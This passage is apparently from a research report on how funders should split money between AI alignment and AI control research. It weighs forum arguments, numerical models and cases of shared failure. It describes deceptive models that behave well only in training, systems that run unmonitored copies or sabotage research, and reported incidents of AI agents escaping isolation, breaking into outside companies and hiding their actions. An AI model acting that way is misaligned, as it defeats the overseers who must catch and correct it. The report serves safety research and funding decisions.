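Wentworth's argument also gives little support to present alignment work. One commenter objected that careless managers and poor researchers would ruin any safety programme, so singling out control made no sense. Wentworth answered that deep technical understanding makes it much easier for organisations to act well, as in electrical engineering, but he agreed that several other branches of safety research have the same weaknesses as control. He doubts that most current alignment methods would survive even fairly minor changes in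 how AI systems work. A funder who accepts his reasoning should therefore not simply move people from control to existing alignment projects.

### A two-phase example

Another commenter under Wentworth's essay put numbers on the two stages. Early transformative AI causes a catastrophe with a probability of 10 per cent, and superintelligence does so with a probability of 99 per cent. Humanity has to survive both, so the stages are successive hurdles, and its chance is

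0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

A billion dollars for control lowers the risk in the early phase from 10 to 5 per cent, which raises the chance of getting through both phases safely from 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. A billion for alignment instead lowers the later risk from 99 to 98 per cent, which raises the chance to 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The gain from alignment is 18 times as large.

The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving either phase, because the two fields are similarly neglected and similarly tractable. The odds are then 9 to 1 in the early phase and 1 to 99 in the later one. Doubling them matters far more where they are poor. The advantage of alignment therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the later phase is:

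| Risk in the later phase | Survival now | After a billion for control | After a billion for alignment | Alignment's gain divided by control's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 0.009 | 0.0095 | 0.018 | 18 |
| 50 per cent | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 10 per cent | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 1 |

Only the top row comes from the commenter. The others apply the same assumption to lower risks.

The commenter would still spend billions on both fields, because even the smaller gain is cheap. Increasing the chance that eight billion people survive by 0.0005 saves four million lives in expectation, at $250 each. This is a sound reason to raise more money for AI safety, but it does not help a funder divide a fixed budget. With these numbers, the next billion should always go to the phase with the worse odds. Alignment would need about ten billion dollars before the later phase became as safe as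 the early one. The four funders listed above expect to give a total of $1.7 billion in 2026, so all of a realistic budget would go to alignment.

Control does better if it also helps in the later phase. A commenter who develops safety evaluations thought that the early systems need only help build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, which is easier than solving the alignment of superintelligence. If control prevented sabotage of that work, it would improve the odds in both phases. To match alignment in the example, it would have to raise the chance of surviving the later phase from 1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. That is nearly as large as the gain from a billion dollars of alignment research, so control is difficult to justify on the commenter's figure of 99 per cent.

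### How one author arrived at 8:1

The July 2026 author compares safeguards by the range of capability over which they prevent a takeover, which the author calls a window. Control's window opens at the weakest system that could take over if nobody had done any control research, and closes at the first system that control cannot contain. On an invented intelligence scale, the author puts the opening at 200 points and supposes that the most basic control measures move the close to 225. A good window is wide and comes late, because more capable systems can do more alignment research while it is open.

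The author expects an additional researcher to extend alignment's window further than control's, and to later systems. The author argues that taking over the world is hard, so any system capable of it would already be very hard to control. The author also thinks that the early stages of training are fairly forgiving, and that erasing the alignment they produce would take a great deal of reinforcement learning. No measurements support either claim. The author concludes that control would be about a quarter as effective as alignment if both fields had the same number of researchers.

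Alignment has four researchers for every one in control, and the smaller field should have more good ideas left to try. This might have made control four times as attractive as it would be if the fields were the same size. But the author guesses that control runs out of ideas twice as fast, and so gives it only a twofold boost. Because control would be at a fourfold disadvantage if the fields were equal in size, alignment remains twice as good a choice for the next researcher. If the boost doubles whenever the ratio doubles, then at 8:1 it reaches four and cancels the disadvantage.

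The recommended change depends entirely on the guess about ideas. Without it, control's boost at the present ratio would be four, and 4:1 would already be the right division. The last step also depends on how the boost grows with the ratio. If it grew with the square root of the ratio, it would still be two at 4:1 but would not reach four until 16:1. The author calls several of these inputs rough impressions and does not think that missing the ideal by a factor of two is a serious mistake.

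The author also does not want to move researchers out of control work. The additional alignment researchers would come from other work, such as interpretability. If established organisations kept 40 people in control, they would need to raise the number in alignment from 180 to 320 by moving 140 of the 530 people who now do neither.

### Replies to the 8:1 proposal

One reply accepted that alignment should have significantly more people than control, but put the ratio at three or four to one. Its author argued that alignment work on the next few generations of systems has become more tractable, but that AI companies already want much of it for competitive reasons, so outside money adds less. The July author had not taken this into account, and agreed. The 8:1 ratio was meant for the whole field, so if companies already had 16 alignment researchers for each one in control, an outside community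 as productive as the companies would need a ratio of only about 5:1 to bring the field to 8:1.

Several commenters thought the window opens too late, because a system might sabotage alignment research or set up unauthorised copies of itself long before it could take over the world. Preventing this, they argued, would leave people better prepared for its successors. Another commenter argued that if a model cheats in 10 per cent of difficult cases in ordinary work, control measures might reduce that to 2 per cent, which would help even if the model had no long-term plans. This commenter also wanted a ratio well below 8:1.

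The July author had raised one possible reason not to use control at all, which was that treating AI systems as enemies might make them more likely to become enemies. A commenter suggested that accounts of harsh control measures could enter the next generation's training data and teach the model to see itself as an untrusted adversary. If so, control would make alignment failures more frequent, interfering more directly than the staff complacency Sagan described in nuclear security. Others replied that a system so easily influenced would be too fragile to be very useful, and that developers could reduce the danger with little effort by being honest with their systems about why they use control. The July author did not find the worry strong enough to justify abandoning control, and there seems to be no direct evidence for it yet.

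### Where does joint failure enter these arguments?

The recommendations are hard to compare because some are ratios and others are shares of all safety research. The table converts them, where possible, into control's share of the 750 researchers at established organisations, which is now 5.3 per cent. It also shows whether each argument relies on a belief about whether alignment and control fail together.

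| Position | Control's share | Role of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Xu: about 50/50 | 15 per cent, if the present 220 people in the two fields split evenly | Implied. Control must often hold when alignment is incomplete |
| Shlegeris: no case for less than about 20 per cent | At least 20 per cent | Absent. He argues from the importance of early scheming |
| Redwood co-author | About 20 per cent overall and perhaps 30 per cent at AI companies, for control that relies on a system's behaviour alone | Absent |
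| Wentworth: control has little effect on the main risks | No figure | Implied. Changes in AI systems and work that nobody can check would defeat much current alignment work too |
| Two-phase example: fund both | No figure | Absent. The commenter multiplies the phases as if they were independent |
| July 2026 post: 8:1 | 5.3 per cent, if control keeps its 40 people | Implied. Control is likely to fail before alignment does |
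| Reply: 3–4:1 | 6–8 per cent, if alignment keeps its 180 people | Absent |
| Reply: control cuts cheating from 10 to 2 per cent | No figure | Implied. Control fails in one-fifth of the cases where alignment has failed |

Shlegeris and the July author disagree by more than is apparent from their headline numbers. The July author's 8:1 ratio of alignment to control would give control at most 11 per cent of the field, even if every safety researcher worked on one or the other. Unless researchers moved from other kinds of work, Xu's even split between alignment and control would give control fewer people than Shlegeris's 20 per cent, although it sounds more favourable.

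None of these papers estimates c. Agreeing on a value would not settle the dispute, because in the earlier model a higher c is no reason to move money between alignment and control.

The order in which the safeguards fail does affect the ratio. The July author expects systems to still be aligned in the range where control works. If alignment lasts up to 250 points on the author's scale and control up to 225, control is unnecessary, because alignment works wherever control does. If alignment lasts only up to 205 points, control is the only working safeguard for systems between 205 and 225. The author gives control a quarter of alignment's value, and so presumably thinks it possible, but less likely, that alignment fails first.

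One commenter under the July post expected the opposite. The commenter thought that interpretability tools used for control have much the same underlying problems as alignment, since in both cases it is hard to specify what to look for and to be sure that a method still works in new situations. But alignment has to withstand training that optimises directly for the desired behaviour and exploits every mistake in the specification, while monitoring that developers keep out of training has to withstand only the model. So despite the shared problems, the commenter expected control to keep working well past the point where alignment fails, unless alignment turns out to be easy.

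This disagreement is about how far each method keeps working as systems improve, and how much it matters depends on timing. The conference speakers drew on a forecast with automated programmers by mid-2028 and superintelligence by mid-2029. The forecast is deliberately fast, with an estimated one in four chance that events move at least that quickly. On that timeline, control would have about a year to protect the research needed for a safe handover. A slower transition would make the same control measures more valuable, provided they kept working, and give alignment researchers more time to learn from the systems under control.

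Neglect is the easiest of the three to check, and it changes quickly. Xu wrote when few people worked on control, and he argued partly that such a small field obviously deserved more investment. If control doubled to 80 people at established organisations while alignment stayed at 180, a ratio of 2.25:1, the July author's method would give control a boost of only slightly more than one, and alignment would be about three and a half times as good a choice for the next researcher. By Redwood's figure of 20 per cent, control would still be 70 people short.

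## If present methods may fail together, is the answer new foundations or a halt?

Most people who argue about the ratio between control and alignment assume that at least one of them will work. In August 2026, when he explained why he had returned to lead ARC, Paul Christiano guessed there was a 20–30 per cent chance that existing methods for both would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. A funder who believes him has two options that don't depend on present methods. One is to pay for new methods, and the other is to stop or delay the systems that would need them.

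### How Christiano expects present methods to break

A breakdown, for Christiano, means that developers can't use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. His figure is therefore close to an estimate of c, although he doesn't claim that the breakdown would have a single cause.

He starts with the problem that a model penalised for bad behaviour in its training environments may go on seeking reward and just try harder to avoid the penalty. If it becomes powerful enough, it could cheat without being penalised by escaping human control. A developer who catches it cheating will retrain it, which gives it a reason to stop people from catching it next time. Alignment training that goes wrong in this way produces a model that is hard to monitor because it tries to avoid being caught, so both safeguards would tend to fail on the same systems.

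Christiano also describes a danger that would be harder to notice. A model with an ambitious goal in the wider world would try to get developers to deploy it by doing whatever made it look aligned. If training happened to push a capable model towards such a goal, its test results might improve, and further training might make it smarter without correcting the goal. He considers both outcomes quite possible but isn't sure that more training of the present kind would lead to either.

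He knows these methods well. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to early work on RLHF. He has now joined the foundation's board and its safety and security committee. But he was recruiting for ARC when he published the estimate, and he offered no calculation to support it.

### ARC's two bets

ARC's project begins with a contrast between mathematics and machine learning. Suppose somebody simulates billiard balls on a table and finds that they gather on one side. People can nearly always explain such results, even surprising ones, in a way that agrees with the simulation. A language model's success rate on a simple class of maths problems is also the result of a computational experiment, but nobody can predict that rate from how the model works, so people have to run the model and count its correct answers.

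ARC's first bet is that all such results have good explanations, even in a model with trillions of parameters. Christiano thinks this is very likely. The second bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Training finds complex behaviours by automatic search, so a similar search might find the explanations too, if researchers knew how to set it up. Christiano gives the second bet less than an even chance.

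An explanation could show when good behaviour will stop. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its answers in training would look the same as an honest model's, but an explanation of why they are accurate should reveal this condition. ARC would use such predictions to improve the loss function, the score that training pushes a model to optimise. This would address the vulnerability to deception that RLHF and RLAIF share.

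To reach ARC's most ambitious goals, researchers would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions too hard to settle by running the model many times. Christiano puts the chance of doing all this in time at about 10 per cent. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce takeover risk by a couple of per cent of its present level, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. This figure would follow if success halved the risk, so that a 10 per cent chance of success removed 5 per cent of it, and if two-fifths of that reduction depended on doing the work now.

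If success only halved c, a project with these odds would beat equally costly control research in the earlier example only if c were above 0.29, near the top of Christiano's range.

He doesn't want most researchers to follow him. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods. A funder could accept his estimate of a breakdown and still make only a small change to the budget.

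### Why start before anything has broken?

Waiting would save money if the present methods turn out to work. Christiano's main reason against waiting is that too little time would be left if they broke down. He thinks people could then probably delay uncontrollable AI by months or years, but not decades. Even with dramatic evidence of danger, he considers a four-year delay less likely than not.

He also expects that time to be chaotic. Immediate threats would take up most people's attention, and AI systems might still produce slop when asked for new concepts or strategic decisions. Even if the AI systems did good research, people might struggle to understand it quickly enough to trust it. Thinking done in advance would avoid some of these problems.

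It might still be out of date when people need it, but Christiano cites his own experience as a reason for optimism. In 2016 he described what he thought transformative AI would look like, and he thinks the description fits AI in 2026 well. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be smaller, if anything.

He is less convincing when he says that watching methods fail probably wouldn't teach researchers how to fix them. In his view, a model that would try to take over the US government needs nothing conceptually new compared with one that hacks into Hugging Face for reward. But OpenAI learned from the breach that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their isolation, which developers can change. Failures may show researchers how to fix particular weaknesses even if they don't suggest new foundations.

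### Broken methods and badly used methods

Christiano separates methods that break down from methods that would work but that developers implement badly. He thinks there is a good chance of a takeover through bad implementation alone. After a breakdown, people may still find another approach in time to prevent a takeover. He says his probabilities of a takeover and of a breakdown are similar partly by coincidence.

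Suppose that methods break down in 25 per cent of cases and that people find a replacement in a third of those. Suppose also that bad implementation leads to a takeover in 11 per cent of the cases where the methods hold or are replaced. The total risk is then 25 per cent, a third of which comes from bad implementation. ARC's research would do little to reduce that third. Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like his.

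A critic in the comments thought he was too generous to current methods. The critic argued that no alignment technique companies actually use has a chance of working on much stronger systems, that most of the work is reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards, and that research on generalisation and on detecting misalignment is immature. The critic added that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, although companies differ greatly in their approach to alignment and their investment in it.

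Christiano replied that he did count adjusting the training environments as an existing technique, along with training models on documents about the intended behaviour and having another model monitor their use. He thinks these are more likely to help than the critic does. The critic conceded that adjusted rewards could conceivably be enough, but considered the case for this very weak.

The critic's view implies a high total risk, but not necessarily a high c. If alignment and control each fail 90 per cent of the time for separate reasons, both fail 81 per cent of the time with no common cause. In that case a funder should pay to improve the immature methods, unless they have a limit that no improvement can overcome. Similar incident rates across companies are consistent with either separate causes or a common one. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether a much better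 version of the same technique still fails on the same systems.

### Can ordinary research cut the risk tenfold?

Two researchers disagreed about this in 2025 under Joshua Clymer's post *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*. To answer the objection that AI systems would produce slop, Clymer proposed training them on questions about which human graders have no strong opinions, and scoring them on how well they respond to evidence. Developers could then have several of these systems research a hard question and debate it. Clymer accepts that this fails if the systems are already badly misaligned and only pretend to seek the truth.

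In the discussion on LessWrong, a participant who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt defended ordinary machine-learning research. (The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel introduces Greenblatt as chief scientist at Redwood Research.) He guessed that doing a huge amount of this research very well, with powerful AI systems available to experiment on, would cut the risk of AI takeover from 50 to 5 per cent. His critic, apparently Jeremy Gillen, replied that a 90 per cent reduction could not be right, because the ideas would largely succeed or fail together. Mistakes in carrying out the control scheme would add further risk.

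Both could be partly right. Consider only the cases in which a takeover would have happened without the research, and let s be the share of them in which every idea fails for the same reason. In the other cases, the research leaves a fraction r of the risk. The risk after the research is

0.5 × (s + (1 − s)r).

For this to be 5 per cent, the bracket has to equal 0.1, so s can't be more than 0.1 even if the research works perfectly in every other case. With s at 0.3, the risk can't fall below 15 per cent. Gillen's objection therefore succeeds if the shared failure accounts for more than a tenth of the original danger, but some correlation between the ideas is not enough by itself.

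Christiano's figures suggest a higher chance of shared failure. If a breakdown always led to takeover, the risk of takeover would be at least his 20–30 per cent, well above 5 per cent. But he was talking about existing methods, while Greenblatt's guess covers future research that could produce replacements for them.

They also disagreed about how much AI systems could speed up the work. Greenblatt thought that systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but not to have interesting ideas, could plausibly make safety research five to ten times as fast. Gillen replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90 per cent of the research. Even if AI did them instantly, people would still have to do the rest, so research could go at most ten times as fast if the tasks made up 90 per cent of it, and twice as fast if they made up half. Gillen prefers new foundations because he believes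 that alignment depends mainly on somebody gaining a deep understanding of intelligence.

Greenblatt doesn't think money alone would produce the improvement he describes. Some of the research can start now, but much of it becomes far easier once powerful systems exist, and he doubts that a billion dollars would get ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it well. On a Redwood Research podcast he put the overall probability of a misaligned takeover at about 35 per cent. The gap between this and 5 per cent suggests he doesn't expect anyone to make the full effort.

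### What does joint failure add to the case for a halt?

A halt reduces every kind of risk from new systems, so its value rises with the total risk. A high c is only one possible reason for a high total. The next table keeps the total risk at 28 per cent and varies its source. The halt in the last column normally prevents half of all dangerous deployments permanently. The figures are percentage-point reductions in risk.

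| Main source of the risk | Halving control's failure rate | Halving the common cause | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (a and b both 0.53, c = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| A technical common cause (a and b both 0.2, c = 0.25) | 1.5 | 12 | 14 |
| Competition, which also defeats the halt (a and b both 0.2, c = 0.25) | 1.5 | 12 | 1.5 |

The halt is worth the same in the first two rows. Joint failure makes it look better only by comparison, because ordinary control research becomes much less useful. A funder could therefore argue for a halt without mentioning joint failure, by showing that the total risk is high and that nobody is likely to reduce it quickly.

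The last row shows a problem with treating halting as a backup for everything else. If companies abandon their safeguards because they fear falling behind, they will probably refuse to halt for the same reason. Halting is a good backup when the safeguards share a technical weakness, but not when competition causes them to fail together.

### On what grounds are people calling for a slowdown?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of a sudden breakdown, joint failure is a direct argument for a halt. If c is close to 1, better versions of the present safeguards can hardly help, and new foundations may come too late. MIRI has called for an international halt. But this argument also assumes that humanity would not survive its first serious mistake, since otherwise people could learn from the breakdown and try again.

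The most widely signed appeal of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", has a different basis. Employees of leading AI companies published it on 28 July. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would be for slowing development if it ever becomes necessary, so a person could sign without thinking that companies should slow down today.

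Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement. It opens with the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories say they worry that automation could speed up progress while companies are under intense pressure to compete. Fast progress and competition could each make safeguards fail together, but the signatories' concern would apply even if every safeguard failed independently, because faster progress would still leave less time to improve each one.

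Some tools for a slowdown would take years to build. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If the comparison is fair, governments should start building these tools long before anyone is sure a halt is necessary.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies may have to pace development so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities. On this argument, even a company with excellent safeguards might have to slow down, because society would still need time to prepare.

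Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power artificial superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies. Alignment and control don't remove this danger even when both work, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants can help a user who wants to do harm. He also thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, the earlier model leaves out a risk that a halt would reduce and that successful safety research might increase.

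### A pause only helps if somebody uses it

Unlike a permanent halt, a pause is only as valuable as what people achieve during it. In a forum discussion in March 2025, a participant who was apparently Greenblatt guessed that a well-run one-year pause at a fairly competent company would cut the risk to about 20 per cent, from about 40 per cent with a token effort. He had very low confidence in these numbers.

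His idea of a pause is closer to a reallocation than a shutdown. The company gives a year's worth of its resources to safety, either by stopping other progress for a year or by assigning half of its computing power and researchers to safety for two years. He thought this was much easier to achieve than a 20-year pause. He expected a large benefit from the first year, so he would have kept aiming for the short pause even if he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that alignment needed decades.

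The answer depends on what research people can complete in a year. In the second row of the last table, using a pause to halve control's failure rate would reduce the risk from 28 to 26.5 per cent, while using it to halve the probability of the common cause would reduce the risk to 16 per cent. So when safeguards share a weakness, a pause and work on new foundations are more useful together than apart. Researchers who start this work early may need a shorter pause, and those who start only when the pause begins may not finish.

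A pause also has to stay focused on its purpose. Christiano's expectation that emergencies would consume most of people's attention applies here too. If the pause follows a frightening incident, companies may spend it fixing the weakness behind that incident and leave the deeper common cause unaddressed.

### When one company stops and the others don't

Axios describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather all of them slow down than all of them race, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do, so they all race.

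Suppose six companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would let a company halve its own risk. The total risk is 26.5 per cent if none pauses, 24.6 per cent if one does, and 14.1 per cent if all six do. A company that pauses alone therefore bears the full cost of its pause but lowers the total risk by less than two percentage points, while a joint pause lowers it by more than twelve.

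A company can still have good reasons to stop alone. OpenAI paused its model training after the breach of Hugging Face without needing a rival's agreement. When a company's own system is out of control, continuing may be bad for business as well as dangerous. Such a pause is much more likely after an obvious accident than when the company has only an argument that its safeguards might fail together.

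This is why work on the tools in "Pacing the Frontier" could be a better use of resources than a campaign for an immediate halt. A company that can check whether its rivals have stopped has less reason to fear stopping first. Such tools reduce the part of c that comes from competition and would make a later halt more likely to hold, though they don't strengthen any safeguard. They would achieve little if a government wanted the race to continue.

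### Could control make a halt less likely?

Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control might prevent the accidents that would persuade people to act. If alignment is going well, control has little effect. If alignment is failing, control mostly stops AI systems that would have failed to take over anyway, because governments and other institutions are hard for a single agent to overthrow. Stopping these systems also prevents the moderately large accident that would have served as a warning. The remaining possibilities are small incidents, which nobody takes seriously, and a full takeover, which leaves no time to respond.

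Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods of an ordinary decade but is too small for a 50-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the damage is worse when the large flood comes. He also doubts that a company would tell the public much about an incident its control measures had stopped, and expects vague assurances that the safety systems worked as designed. He makes an exception for containment based on formal methods or theory, which he thinks has a better chance of working on later systems.

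The effect could matter. Suppose a warning accident has a 30 per cent chance of happening and would reduce the later risk of catastrophe from 40 to 20 per cent. The overall risk is then 34 per cent. If control cuts the chance of the accident to 10 per cent and does nothing else, the overall risk rises to 38 per cent. Control would have to directly reduce the later risk by about a tenth to offset this. That is a modest requirement, and the calculation ignores the harm from the accident itself.

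A commenter disputed the idea that control hides evidence, arguing that developers who look for misbehaviour are more likely to find it. The commenter worried mainly that a system might secretly run unmonitored copies of itself inside a company, or sabotage the company's research. If the company doesn't catch this, probably nobody will until it is too late. If half of the accidents that control prevents in the last example still produce the same response, because the company catches and reports them, the overall risk would be 36 per cent. Control would then have to reduce the later risk by only about 6 per cent to break even.

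Kulveit replied by asking who receives the evidence. A safety team that catches its model trying to escape has evidence that the public doesn't, and he doubted that any leading company would shut down because of it. He pointed to aviation, where governments often acted on known dangers only after people had died. Another participant thought it naively evil to let the world walk knowingly into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit answered that he wasn't asking anyone to create one.

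The events of July 2026 support part of his case. The same commenter had thought it pretty unlikely that a weak AI system would escape and do obvious damage that provoked a much stronger reaction than a caught attempt would. In the OpenAI case, internal alerts before the breach led to little more than a repair and a few days without testing. The public breach was followed by a pause in training, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt viscerally. If OpenAI is right that its present monitoring would have raised an early alarm, good control might have prevented both the harm and the warning that people took from it.

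But this is a single case, and the response may not have made later systems much safer. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared within weeks of the breach, but it opens with the automation of AI research and might have attracted many signatures without the breach. Hugging Face's security staff also detected the intrusion independently, and without such detection even a real accident may not become a public warning.

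### The climber who is certain to fall

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more general argument that applies to alignment as well as control. They give the example of a rock climber four feet above the ground who asks you for chalk. You are certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall from a more dangerous height, and you should refuse.

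One argument against providing AI safety measures has four premises. A serious safety failure, roughly an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure. And people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. The argument concludes that people shouldn't provide the safety measures.

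The three philosophers treat this as a puzzle and consider several ways out. An optimist might reject the first premise, hoping that safety improves faster than the danger grows. The philosophers reply that safety depends on fallible people, and that each step towards near-perfect protection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. They add that even if safety and danger grow equally fast, chance will eventually put danger ahead, and a later failure is worse.

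Another option is to reduce the damage when the failure comes, as a net would for the climber. They accept that this is useful for ordinary harms, but argue that undoing a catastrophe is even harder than preventing it, and that no remedy restores lost lives. They do allow that some measures can both prevent a failure and soften it, like handles fixed to the rock that help the climber get higher and that she could also grab if she fell. Some control measures may do both. Limits on access make an escape less likely and may also reduce the damage if the system misbehaves.

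The philosophers find it harder to answer the reply that people learn from failure. Their first answer is that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too, which assumes that the climbing goes on. They consider it naive to hope that a worse first fall would end all climbing for good, but admit that they have no decisive argument against that hope.

A numerical example shows why halting matters so much here. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, while control would postpone the failure until it would kill a million. If nothing can prevent the failure, control makes the result a hundred times worse. Now suppose that after the smaller disaster companies carry on with probability g, and that a later failure then kills a million people. Without control, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 plus g times a million. With control, people have some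 probability h of halting before the failure, and the expected number is (1 − h) times a million. Control is better when

h > 0.99 − g.

If there is a 30 per cent chance that a small disaster would stop development, g is 0.7, and control is better if the extra time it provides has more than a 29 per cent chance of leading to a halt. Both this argument and Kulveit's therefore depend on whether a limited disaster or a longer period of keeping dangerous systems under control makes a lasting halt more likely. The case for control is much stronger if researchers can also use that period to make alignment work, since a halt is then no longer the only way to avoid the later disaster.

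### What control can do for a halt

The commenter who answered Kulveit thought control could do more than produce evidence. It might extend how long people can contain scheming systems, let them get useful alignment work from those systems, or let developers catch the systems often enough to understand what went wrong. It can also prevent a takeover that starts inside a company, which no public reaction could undo.

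Control would still be necessary during a pause, because companies would presumably keep using their existing systems, some of which might be misaligned. If people could run those systems safely, they would also give up less by pausing, since customers would keep their products and researchers could study the systems.

But a company that can operate a misaligned system safely may also conclude that it doesn't need to stop. Another reader of Kulveit's post noticed that an OpenAI statement about restricting how it deploys risky models could be read as allowing the company to keep using a model it knew to be scheming, as long as the model stayed in a restricted environment. That would be useful if the company were trying to learn how to build a trustworthy successor. But if it used the arrangement to train a more powerful system by the same methods, control would have the effect that Cappelen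 and colleagues attribute to chalk.

A funder can try to influence which of these happens. It could support control work at organisations that publish the attempts they catch, or by outside investigators who have the right to publish them. This would address much of Kulveit's worry about hidden warnings. Developers could also decide in advance which discoveries would make them stop. These conditions are easier to agree on before a valuable model has met one, though a company under enough competitive pressure may still find a reason to continue.

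## Which evidence would justify a different division?

Evidence matters to the division of a budget only if it could shift a belief far enough to change the best choice. A funder who would buy the same research whatever a test found has no budgetary reason to pay for the test. News about AI safety often doesn't meet this standard, even when it matters for other reasons. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a report in which the company's head of safety systems explained that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is evidence about how often alignment fails, but it doesn't show whether control would have failed on the same occasions, which the funder also needs to know.

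### When does a test result change the choice?

The following example is an illustration made for this report. A funder thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that c, the shared-failure probability, is 0.25, and a 70 per cent chance that it is only 0.01. The expected value of c is then

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.082.

As before, alignment and control each fail 20 per cent of the time without a common cause, so q is 0.04. If reducing c costs three times as much as an equal proportional improvement in either safeguard (k = 3), money is better spent on the common cause only if c is above 0.111. The funder therefore starts by paying for ordinary alignment or control research.

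A research team now offers to test whether the safeguards tend to fail together. If c is 0.25, there is a 75 per cent chance that the test will find joint failure. If c is 0.01, the chance is 25 per cent. A finding of joint failure is three times as likely under the higher value, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of that value to

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.5625.

| | Chance of this result | Probability that c is 0.25 | Expected c | Better purchase |
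|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 0.30 | 0.082 | Ordinary research |
| The test finds joint failure | 40 per cent | 0.56 | 0.145 | Work on the common cause |
| The test finds separate failures | 60 per cent | 0.125 | 0.040 | Ordinary research |

The test has some value even though only a finding of joint failure would change the choice. If returns are proportional to spending, the test makes the rest of the budget about 13 per cent more effective on average, so it is worth up to about 12 per cent of the budget. A finding of joint failure would also raise the total risk per deployment from about 0.12 to 0.18, making a permanent halt about one and a half times as valuable.

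A weaker test might not be worth running on its own, because a single result changes the choice only if it is at least 1.7 times as likely under the higher value of c as under the lower. A result 1.5 times as likely would raise the expected c to 0.104, just short of the threshold. Two independent results of that strength would raise it to 0.128, so small studies can change the choice if their results are combined.

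Evidence about k or q can also change the choice by moving the threshold. With k = 10, the threshold is 0.29, so the funder should not make the change even if it were certain that c is 0.25. With k below about 2.1, the funder should already be working on the common cause. Bad news about alignment can raise the threshold. If alignment turns out to fail 40 per cent of the time without a common cause, q doubles and the threshold rises to 0.21. The results for GPT-6.1 Astra, if they affect this budget at all, are therefore a reason to spend more on ordinary safeguards.

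### How much can one incident show?

In the model, control fails in 70 per cent of the cases where alignment has failed if c is 0.25, and in 24 per cent if c is 0.01. A single alignment failure that control does not stop is therefore almost three times as likely under the higher value, so it is about as strong a piece of evidence as the finding of joint failure in the example. A single alignment failure that control does stop is about 2.5 times as likely under the lower value.

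These ratios hold only if researchers would have learned of the case whatever its outcome, and published incidents don't meet this condition. If every joint failure is published but only 2 per cent of catches are, as assumed earlier, joint failures make up 99 per cent of published incidents when c is 0.25 and 94 per cent when it is 0.01. A published incident is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely to be a joint failure under the higher value, and learning that it was one raises the expected c only from 0.082 to 0.085.

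A company may also choose to announce the detections that make its safeguards look good. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in a replay of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's expanded monitoring system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolation. In September, when another model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

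The September case is the better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what the monitors would have to find. Alignment and isolation failed together, as they had in July, which suggests that the two are strongly dependent. Monitoring then worked, which suggests that c is lower for all three safeguards together. But two catches are a very small sample. Even if both were fair trials, they would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with monitoring that misses up to 78 per cent of such cases.

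### Which observations favour which research?

The next table lists some observations that researchers could plausibly make in the next few years.

| Observation | What it implies about joint failure | What gains |
|---|---|---|
| Several safeguards miss the same cases in one shared test | Strong evidence of dependence, though the reason may only be that some cases are harder | Work on the common cause, including new foundations. A halt also gains, because the total risk is higher |
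| Different developers' methods fail at similar rates | Very little | Nothing, until somebody tests the methods on the same cases |
| A jump in capability weakens several safeguards at once | Either a common cause or several separate weaknesses | A slowdown in both cases, and new foundations if the failures overlap |
| One safeguard reliably catches another's misses | Evidence of low dependence at present levels of capability | Ordinary alignment and control |
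| ARC's technical bet succeeds | Almost nothing about c, but lowering it becomes cheaper | New foundations |
| ARC's technical bet fails | Almost nothing about c, but lowering it becomes harder | Ordinary research, or a halt if c is high |

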